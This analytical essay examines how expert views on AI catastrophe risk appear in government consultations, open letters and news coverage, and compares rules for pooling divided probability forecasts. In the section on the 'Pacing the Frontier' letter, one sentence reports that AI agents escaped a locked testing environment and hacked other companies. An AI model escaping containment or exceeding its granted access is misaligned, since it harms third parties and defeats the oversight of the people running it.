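Suppose Dana puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% without compulsory testing and 19% with it, because she expects a dangerous AI to pass the tests. Eli's figures are 3% and 1%. Dana is far more worried, but Eli has twice as much reason to support testing.

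### What analysts have counted

In February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. It published 10,068 responses that April. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the Washington think tank IFP, attributes 9,313 of them to individuals. About 95% of the individual responses concerned AI and copyright, and over 90% were extremely short and contained little about policy. An average of all the responses would mostly reflect anger about what AI is doing to artists.

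Analysts have handled this in different ways. IFP extracted recommendations from 721 organisations. *AI in every home*, by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, looks for common themes in comments from 755 organisations. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, excluded 485 comments that were unserious, off-topic or too vague, and sorted the other 9,583 into 16 from big technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". More than nine in ten of the civil society comments came from individuals.

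In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied submissions to 40 federal requests for comment about AI. They excluded 10,452 of the 13,698 submissions because they were shorter than two pages. After further exclusions, such as mass campaigns, they recorded the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

None of these analyses records how likely the writers think a catastrophe is, or counts the submissions that mention one. Carvão and colleagues come closest. They had a language model give each comment up to two of six labels. One label, "safety advocate", is for people whose priority is to reduce long-term and catastrophic risks, but a writer who fears catastrophe and spends most of the submission on other matters would get other labels. They also instructed the model to use "national security hawk" for comments that stress American leadership in international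 competition, which is a natural theme in a letter to the White House.

The "safety advocate" label can also be too broad. Carvão and colleagues apply it to Intel because the company recommended hardware that keeps data secure and tools that trace where components come from, though neither has much to do with catastrophe. In an early check, two language models gave the same worldview label in about 85% of cases, but matching labels can still be wrong.

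IFP tagged 605 of its 4,784 recommendations, or 13%, as about evidence of AI's risks. These include standard tests for new models, outside audits and systems for reporting incidents. The category covers everyday failures as well as disasters, and one organisation can supply several recommendations, so 13% isn't the share of organisations worried about catastrophe.

Canada's consultation on its AI strategy is harder to use because the official summary doesn't make clear who, or how many, held the views it describes, as BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out. In October 2025, more than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions. The summary, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* (2026) by ISED, the responsible ministry, reports that officials used four language models to pick out common themes. Technology workers and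 companies made up 35% of participants and academia 12%, according to ISED's website.

*We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, by the Canadian news site BetaKit, counted how often various topics came up. The same method could show how many people mentioned extinction, but it would miss anyone who described the danger in other words and include people who mentioned extinction only to dismiss it.

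The people who answer consultations are also unusual. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of three governments' consultations on AI risk, finds that all three relied heavily on their own websites to collect comments. There is little evidence that the US government did targeted outreach beyond speeches and formal notices, so the people most likely to respond were those who already followed government announcements.

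### Five submissions compared

Carvão and colleagues also read 45 of the White House submissions closely. The table compares five of these, from a civil rights coalition, an AI company, an older technology company and two venture capital firms. They were chosen because the paper describes what each wanted on testing or assessment and because they come from different parts of the debate. They illustrate a range of positions but can't show how common each one is.

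| Submitter | Testing and assessment | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Legally enforceable bias audits and impact assessments | Clear documentation of how AI systems reach decisions |
| Anthropic | Compulsory tests if there is evidence that AI poses critical national security risks | A government institute that can test models; tighter export controls |
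| IBM | Voluntary impact assessments instead of compulsory outside audits | Separate duties for developers and users; controls on the riskiest uses |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposes complex compliance rules based on "speculative fear" | Punishment for people who use AI to do harm |
| True Ventures | Opposes state-level impact assessments | Limits on developers' liability; a centre for sharing information about cyber threats |

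In the passages Carvão and colleagues quote, none of the five submitters asks for licences or a pause, and only True Ventures' information centre comes close to incident reporting. On testing, IBM's voluntary assessments are a middle option between compulsory audits and no assessment. Two submitters want compulsory checks, the Leadership Conference because it worries about wrongful arrests and unfair refusals of credit, and Anthropic because it worries about threats to national security.

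IAPP describes organisations as "generally split" between those that shared the administration's focus on innovation and those that wanted more guardrails. It adds that even organisations closer to the administration's position saw some need for guardrails, which suggests a good deal of overlap between the two camps. IAPP doesn't say how many organisations took each position.

Some of the strictest demands came from people who were not mainly worried about catastrophe. Carvão and colleagues describe 463 responses that lacked a valid second label and were deeply hostile to the direction of AI development. A dominant theme was that AI companies steal creative work. Some wanted AI development to halt, and many dismissed AI as overhyped. A person can therefore support a halt while doubting that AI will ever be powerful enough to threaten humanity.

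### What submissions leave out

A consultation's questions affect the answers. The White House wanted its plan to ensure that burdensome requirements "do not hamper private sector AI innovation", according to NITRD, the federal office that helped collect the responses. An organisation that favoured a pause might reasonably have asked for something more modest, since a pause had no chance of being adopted.

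Organisations also write to influence policy. OpenAI's submission warned against a "patchwork" of regulations and asked for federal law to override state laws. Its head, Sam Altman, had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI less than two years earlier. He may have become less worried, or the company may have thought that mentioning extinction wouldn't help its case. IFP found that the leading AI developers tended to avoid discussing evidence of risks in their recommendations.

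Tran and colleagues distinguish "issue advocates", who cite evidence that narrows a government's options to the ones they favour, from "honest brokers", who cite evidence that widens them. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. A small cluster of organisations made over half of all self-citations.

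If opposed submitters cited separate bodies of research, that could be evidence of camps. Tran and colleagues mention earlier work by Furnas and colleagues on congressional committees and think tanks, in which only 5% of cited papers were cited on both sides of the party divide. But Tran and colleagues' AI study groups commenters by type of organisation, so it doesn't show whether supporters and opponents of regulation cite different papers.

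Even a sincere submission doesn't show how likely its author thinks a catastrophe is. Somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% might support compulsory testing because it is cheap, and somebody who puts it at 50% might oppose testing because it would give people false confidence. To find out how beliefs about risk relate to policy views, researchers need data on both from the same people. They could collect this on a small scale in Canada, where the government has published all 32 papers and reports from its 28-person expert committee, according to the law professor Michael Geist (2026). A researcher could ask each member for a p(doom) and compare the answers with what they recommended. The minister's office set up the committee, however, so its members may not be typical of Canadian experts.

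*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises more than 60 comments on its draft without naming the commenters. Academia, business and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the comments. Leaving out names protected people's privacy and may have encouraged frankness, but it also means that nobody can match most of the comments with the commenters' published views on risk.

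### A signature is a yes or no

Everyone who signs an open letter endorses the same words, which makes letters easier to compare than submissions. But people can only sign or not sign, so a letter creates two groups whatever the spread of opinion.

Suppose, as an illustration, that respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey would sign a letter if they put the probability of an extremely bad outcome above a certain threshold, and that the threshold is higher for more alarming letters.

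| Researchers sign if their probability is | Sign | Don't sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 58% | 42% |
| 10% or more | 38% | 62% |
| 25% or more | 10% | 90% |

The researchers' opinions are the same in every row, with no visible gap between them. With the second letter, a researcher who puts the risk at 9% and one who puts it at 11% end up on opposite sides, while the one at 11% is on the same side as someone at 90%.

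The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, is a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei and Altman all signed. The sentence includes no probability or policy, so the signatures don't show how worried the signatories were. Somebody who puts the risk at 1% could sign because a 1% chance of everyone dying is still terrible, while somebody who puts it at 10% could refuse because they think present harms deserve the attention. The statement does show that concern about extinction was respectable among prominent researchers and executives. Similarly, most of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

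"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, makes a conditional policy request. It urges the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The letter is therefore open to people who want to slow down today as well as those who want the tools but never expect to use them. OpenAI's statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, puts the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

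Timing may also have increased the number of signatories. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident rattled even Altman, who later said that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development". A few days after the letter appeared, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

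It is even harder to interpret a missing signature. The share of people who sign is

share who see the letter × share of those who agree × share of those who are willing to sign

If half of a profession sees a letter, 80% of those who see it agree with it, and a quarter of those who agree sign it, then 10% of the profession will sign. Counting the other 90% as opponents would be badly wrong, because only a fifth of those who saw the letter disagreed with it.

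Anthropic is a real example of a company whose position a list of signatories would not have shown. Willison notes that it was absent from another open letter that summer, which defended AI models that anybody can download and modify. Three days later, Anthropic published a response in which Amodei warned about the misuse of AI but said that the company had "never advocated for a ban" on such models.

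### Slower, but no pause

Amodei's own proposals are hard to classify as for or against slowing AI, and they have become stricter over time. In March 2025, Anthropic wanted mandatory testing if evidence of critical risks appeared. By June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, so that safety work could keep up.

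*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law for the most advanced AI with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases.

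He rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely. He also objects to treating the odds of catastrophe as fixed, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. If he is right, anyone who estimates p(doom) is partly forecasting those decisions.

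Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, not the recommended 60 to 90, and it has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) presents the shorter wait as a sign of commercial pressure. Anthropic could still sincerely believe in the longer wait, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law would hold them all back. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls even the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

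David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company is using regulation to protect itself from competition. He argues that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs the rules would impose, but that these costs would be unworkable for the many small custom models other businesses use. To illustrate with invented figures, a $2 million audit would add 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion model and triple the cost of a $1 million one.

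The strength of this objection depends on which models the law covers. Amodei describes his proposal as legislation for frontier AI, so a sensible threshold could exempt most small models. But a threshold would not help a new company trying to build a frontier model on a smaller budget. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Extending the rules to small models would strengthen Sacks's point about costs.

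Sacks thinks fears about AI are "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026), but his argument about fixed costs doesn't depend on that, and somebody with a p(doom) of 20% could accept it. According to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), he would hold AI companies responsible through product liability instead of a system of government approval. True Ventures also opposes heavy regulation, but it wanted to limit developers' liability. On liability, Sacks is closer to Amodei, who wants to keep existing liability and add regulation.

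Other critics share Amodei's worries but distrust him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Yet he strongly agrees with Amodei that companies should remain liable for harm and that states should be free to pass stricter AI safety laws than Congress does. Most of the technology companies that wrote to the White House in 2025 instead wanted federal law to override state law.

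## How news coverage presents the disagreement

Few people read survey papers or consultation responses, so most of what the public knows about AI experts' views comes from the news. Scientific American observed that the January 2024 headlines about AI Impacts' 2023 survey were all variations on researchers seeing a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

Grace and colleagues got a median answer of 5% when they asked researchers about the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* and The Independent's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* make that figure sound like a joint estimate. When Grace and colleagues asked separately about "extremely bad" outcomes, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5%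 chance.

Many reporters confused the questions or changed what the figures meant. Business Insider treated a minimum as an estimate, and Felton (2024) mistook the median for the mean in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*.

| Outlet or writer | What the article reported | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor | A majority thought there was a 5% chance | 58% gave at least 5% |
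| Business Insider | Almost 58% put the threat at around 5% | 20% answered from 5% up to 10%, and 38% answered 10% or more |
| The Independent | 48% of participants saw a 5% chance | 48% of the *optimists* gave at least 5%; among all participants it was 58% |
| Gizmodo | A 5% chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity | The median on the loss-of-control question was 10% |
| Gizmodo | About half of the optimists gave a "non-zero" chance | About half of them gave at least 5% |
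| Felton | A mean of 5%, with or without a 100-year deadline | Medians of 5%; the means were 14.4% with the deadline and 16.2% without |

Reporting "at least 5%" as "5%" hides most of the disagreement, because about two thirds of the 58% had answered 10% or more.

The omission of "at least" before "5%" may have spread from a single New Scientist article. FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) includes the phrase in its headline but drops it in the text, and credits New Scientist. The news site OODA Loop carries what appears to be New Scientist's own text, which has the same mistake. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* also quotes New Scientist but gets the threshold right.

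One error in the coverage came from the researchers. In one passage, Grace and colleagues write that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or disempowerment, but their chart counts answers of 10% *or higher*. The difference could be large because 10% is a common answer. Felton quoted the passage accurately and repeated the error.

News outlets could also make the same figure sound alarming or comforting. Business Insider stressed that most researchers don't think disaster is very likely. IT Brew opened *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) with "Phew" and then asked whether 5% is good or bad.

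None of these articles invented two camps. A single figure of 5% makes researchers seem to agree far more than they do.

Coverage of the 2025 Delphi study had different problems. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", although the full definition of catastrophe, which Axios gives further down, also covers a $100 billion loss with no deaths. The five risks it lists are those with the highest average harm, not the highest chance of catastrophe, which is why the list includes false information but not misaligned AI. Axios also says that the chances stayed above 10% with precautions, but the chance for competition between developers fell to 7%.

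### Who gets quoted

News stories that focus on individuals could exaggerate disagreement if reporters choose those with the strongest views. Researchers have mostly studied the related question of where the people quoted work.

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat doesn't say how many articles the sample contained, and many of the articles covered company news, where you'd expect people from companies to be quoted.

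Barakat's reading of how the newspaper described its sources is more relevant to the two-camp claim. The newspaper called people inside the industry "experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Its articles tended to cast outsiders as sceptics or contrarians, whatever they had argued. If that is common, an academic with a moderate view could easily be presented as one side of a dispute. But this is a research team's interpretation of one newspaper, with no count of how often this happened.

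Company leaders were already prominent in AI coverage before ChatGPT. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, based on research from 2018, found that a third of articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

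A few academics get most of the remaining attention. Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* tracked news mentions of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the United States and found them heavily concentrated. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the ten most cited scholars received 70% of the media space in both countries over 30 years. The range of opinion that readers see therefore depends heavily on what those few people think.

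Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed the portrayal of AI in 208 articles that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whether it mentioned benefits or costs and whom it cited. They agreed closely when they coded the same articles. The coverage was generally cautious and dealt more with current uses than with speculative futures, but it was more positive when only developers or sellers discussed their own tools.

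Little research looks specifically at news about extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) observes that studies of AI news don't engage with the technology's risks. Horváthová's master's thesis, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (2025), notes that earlier research looked at AI coverage in general and neglected existential risk. Nerlich's *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023) is an informal exception, a survey of about 200 British newspaper articles from 2007 to June 2023. The same names recur in the articles, including Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees. The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, who argued in 2015 that fairly stupid programs could become dangerous if used on a large enough scale, seemed to Nerlich "a lone voice". However, Nerlich searched for the phrase "existential risk", so the survey would under-represent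 sceptics who avoid it.

None of these studies counts how often stories pair an alarmed expert with a dismissive one, or how often they quote someone in between. AI Impacts' data provide a rough benchmark for anybody who wants to do so. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 42% of researchers answered below 5%, 48% answered from 5% up to 25%, and 10% answered 25% or more. If a reporter picked two of these researchers at random, the chance of getting one from each end would be

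2 × 0.42 × 0.10 = 8.4%

and the chance of getting at least one from the middle would be about 73%. If half of all stories that quote two researchers paired the two ends, reporters would be making the field look much more divided than it is. A real study would have to fix the cut-off points in advance. It would also need a different benchmark for stories that quote risk specialists, who tend to give higher estimates.

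### Conflict, numbers and famous people

Editors have long treated conflict as newsworthy. Tech Brew covered the University College London survey under the headline "AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society." In the survey, 54% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, 33% thought the two about equal and 9% thought the risks greater. "Split" is an odd word for this result, since the first group is six times the size of the last. It better fits another result in the article, that 29% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and about 40% didn't.

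Coverage can also make two people seem to disagree when they are discussing different things. In the article carried by OODA Loop, Katja Grace calls it important that most AI researchers don't find extinction "strongly implausible". The article then says there is no need to panic and turns to Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University, who says that surveys like this have a poor record of predicting AI's development. The quoted objection is to the forecasts, and someone could agree with it and still be very worried, but the sequence reads like an alarmed voice followed by a dismissive one.

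Estimates of the risk also make good headlines. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. CBS News put that estimate in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Axios reported it alongside similar estimates from Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk.

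These figures fall between the extremes, and none puts the chance of extinction above 50%. Among AI Impacts' respondents, 38% to 51% also gave at least 10%, though without Hubinger's ten-year deadline. The coverage therefore includes intermediate numbers but presents the people who give them as one alarmed camp. Part of the reason, as Axios explains, is that people inside an AI company can use "10%" as shorthand for deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while most people outside hear a safety warning.

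Hubinger's post also drew attention because of his job. The same estimate would have been much less surprising from an outside academic than from an employee of a company that builds the technology.

Commercial pressure may favour frightening stories. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Matthew Hutson says that people are naturally inclined to engage more with threatening news. This is plausible, but the content studies above don't measure it. Vicsek and colleagues found mostly cautious coverage, which suggests that commercial pressure doesn't determine everything newspapers print.

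### What carries over from climate coverage

False balance means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one of them. The best-known example is coverage of climate change. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to global warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it.

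Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed participants how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts. They were also worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one, even though they had the exact numbers. If the same happens with AI, adding a survey result to a story about two experts who disagree may not undo the impression that experts in general are divided.

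The comparison with climate fails because nobody has found a similar consensus among experts on AI and extinction. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) rated the abstracts of nearly 12,000 climate papers and found that, among those that took a position, 97% agreed that people are causing global warming. Setting a climate scientist against somebody who denies this makes a fringe view look like half the field. By contrast, about four in ten of AI Impacts' respondents put the extinction risk below 5%, so quoting a sceptic who does the same isn't false balance.

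A news story about AI risk that quotes one expert from each side leaves out everybody in between. Dropping the sceptics to avoid repeating the mistakes of climate coverage would make things worse, because readers would then see a consensus that doesn't exist.

### What stories do to readers

The closest evidence on how coverage affects readers' view of a division comes from American politics. *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes?* (Levendusky and Malhotra, 2016) found that people who read coverage depicting voters as polarized came to believe that voters were further apart than they were. Their own positions became more moderate, but they disliked the other party more. Stories that depict AI experts as polarized might similarly make readers overestimate the gap between the experts. This is an extrapolation, because most readers don't belong to either side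 of the AI dispute and have much less experience of it than of party politics.

Another worry is that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI is doing now. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes this charge against the executives who called for a slowdown in September 2026. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, directly tested whether such stories distract readers, in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

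Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions. Depending on the group, all five were about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of The New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

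| Effect of reading the existential risk headlines | First result | Result in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (study 1) | +0.12, weak evidence |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (study 2), weak evidence | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (study 2), borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |

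The last row shows the only sign of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and about three of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop of 0.42 was borderline significant. It didn't recur in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate all the statements about each kind of outcome instead of just one. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

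This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers care less about present harms. But Lennard's charge is also about what powerful people avoid discussing, and an experiment on readers can't show whether discussion of extinction takes up time that legislators or editors would otherwise spend on data centres and military AI. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't ask participants how divided they thought experts were.

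### Who is heard anyway

Critics who focus on present harms get a lot of space, often by attacking the debate over extinction. A 2023 editorial in Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* criticises the editorial, along with a Washington Post article, for dismissing existential risk. Semafor's report on the AI Impacts survey cites the same editorial as one of three reactions. The others come from a philosopher who thinks today's AI can't do that much damage and from two campaigners who want to slow development. Citing three reactions gives a fuller picture than citing two, but a reader might still conclude that people who care about biased algorithms doubt that AI could kill everyone.

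Fame also helps people get coverage when their views fit neither camp. Rees, whose academic centre at Cambridge some tabloids nicknamed after the *Terminator* films, wrote in 2023 that AI poses a "pandemic-scale threat" but won't mean the death of humanity. In September 2026, the New Yorker writer Joshua Rothman had about twenty minutes on WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* to explain how narratives that either maximise or minimise AI's power can mislead.

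News coverage is most likely to leave out ordinary researchers who see a moderate risk and have no famous job, book or resignation letter. Tech Brew quotes the University College London team's complaint that a few powerful people drown out the range of views among researchers. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also blamed popular culture. One said that superintelligence is very easy to talk about because it makes for vivid stories, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

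### When two sides are enough

Presenting two sides helps readers follow the argument quickly, and it suits decisions that have only two options, such as whether to pass a bill or release a model. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. For somebody deciding whether to build those aircraft, the difference between 10% and 90% hardly matters, since both are far too high. For a decision like that, a reporter may be right to put Hubinger and Roman Yampolskiy on the same side.

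Dividing experts into two camps works only if the reader knows where the line is. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% is on the alarmed side if the most that people should accept is 1%, and on the calm side if the question is whether catastrophe is more likely than not. Many choices about AI are also matters of degree, such as how long a company should wait before using a new model to build the next one.

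Describing the middle takes little space. A reporter could write that about four in ten researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, about half put it between 5% and 25%, and one in ten put it higher.

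## How to combine divided forecasts for policy decisions

A government deciding whether to pay for a safety measure may want a single probability of catastrophe to weigh against the cost. If its panel is divided, it has to pool the forecasts, which means combining them into one probability. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) introduces the problem with a hurricane approaching Miami. The governor of Florida has to decide whether to evacuate, and three models give the storm a 10%, 25% and 70% chance of hitting.

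| Rule | How to calculate it | Result for 10%, 25% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | ( *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ ) / *n* | 35% |
| Median | Take the middle answer, or the midpoint of the two middle answers | 25% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Turn each probability into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*); take the *n*th root of *o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ; turn the result back with *p* = *o* / (1 + *o*) | 31% |
| Extremised geometric mean | Raise the pooled odds to a power *a* above 1 before turning them back | 23% if *a* = 1.5 |

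Taking the geometric mean of odds is equivalent to averaging the log odds. Analysts extremise a pooled forecast by moving it away from 50%, and they do this to means and medians as well as to the geometric mean. A governor who evacuates when the forecast risk reaches 30% would evacuate based on the mean or the geometric mean, but not the median or the extremised figure.

### When each rule gives the right answer

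The mean of the forecasts is correct if one expert is right and nobody can tell which. Suppose one expert says 1%, another says 9%, and you think each equally likely to be right. Your own probability should be 5%. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, confirm this in simulations where they know the true probability and can check which rule recovers it.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, defend the mean as a fair procedure, though not as the best use of the evidence. They cite a theorem that, for questions with more than two possible outcomes, means with equal or unequal weights are the only rules that meet two conditions: if the panel agrees on everything, the pooled opinion matches theirs, and the pooled probability of an event depends only on what people said about that event. With such a rule, nobody can change the panel's figure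 for extinction by adding a question about unemployment.

The geometric mean fails the second condition. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, three experts divide 100% among three outcomes, one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome a probability of 32.5%, so the total is 97.5%. An analyst can scale the figures up so that they total 100%, but then the probability of one outcome depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

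Dietrich and List prefer the geometric mean when experts have all seen the same evidence and interpret it differently. This rule gives the same answer whether the experts learn something new before or after pooling. For example, two experts might put the risk at 1% and 20% before seeing a test result that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The geometric mean gives 33% whether they update before or after pooling. The arithmetic mean gives 40% if they update first and 54% if they pool first, so an official who controlled when the result came out could influence the panel's answer.

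This isn't decisive against the mean, because the test result is also evidence about the experts. The result was more likely according to the expert at 20%. If you give that expert correspondingly more weight afterwards, the mean is 54% in either order.

The geometric mean is also more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to very low answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) compares a pair of forecasts at 1% and 10% with a pair at 0.1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the person who said 0.1% had good reasons, and a weakness if they were overconfident.

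A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that the mean can be absurd, as when nine people say a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 20 million. But the numbers alone don't show which average to use. Another reader replies that the same ten numbers could be answers to a question about a virus's genome, where nine people guessed and the tenth looked it up.

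The median has less theory behind it. Its main attraction is that one extreme answer can't move it far, as long as other answers are near the middle.

Extremising is appropriate when experts have different information. Suppose two experts both start at 1%, and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 10%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 11, so someone with both would multiply the odds by 121 and reach 55%. If the experts had instead started at 50% and come down to 10%, the combined estimate would be about 1.2%. The mean, median and geometric mean of their estimates are 10% in both cases.

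A pooled forecast should be further than the experts' mean from their shared starting point, known as the prior, which may not be 50%. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) proves that when each extra expert adds less new information than the last, multiplying the mean's distance from a known prior by a suitable factor gives a better worst-case guarantee than any rule that doesn't use the prior. With a factor of 1.5, a mean of 10.05% becomes 14.6% if the prior was 1%, and 5.1% if the prior was 20%.

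This is hard to apply to AI risk because the experts don't share a prior, as the 2023 adversarial collaboration showed. Many AI experts have also read the same papers and heard the same arguments. Neyman and Roughgarden note that if experts have exactly the same information, it is best not to extremise at all.

### Why track records don't settle it

On questions with known answers, the mean does worst of the four. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) reports that earlier researchers showed the mean is on average not extreme enough. In a 2014 study that Tammet and colleagues cite, Ville Satopää and others compared pooling rules on about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and an extremised geometric mean did best. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds beat the median, and the median beat the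 mean.

The evidence for extremising is more mixed. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that slight extremising is more likely to help than to harm. On the Metaculus questions, raising the odds to the power 2.5 worsened the logarithmic score. The best power also changes over time, since Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than switching from the mean to the geometric mean.

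Results from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament give some support for using the median. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on questions resolved by mid-2025, the participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But they were no more accurate than simple extrapolation of past trends.

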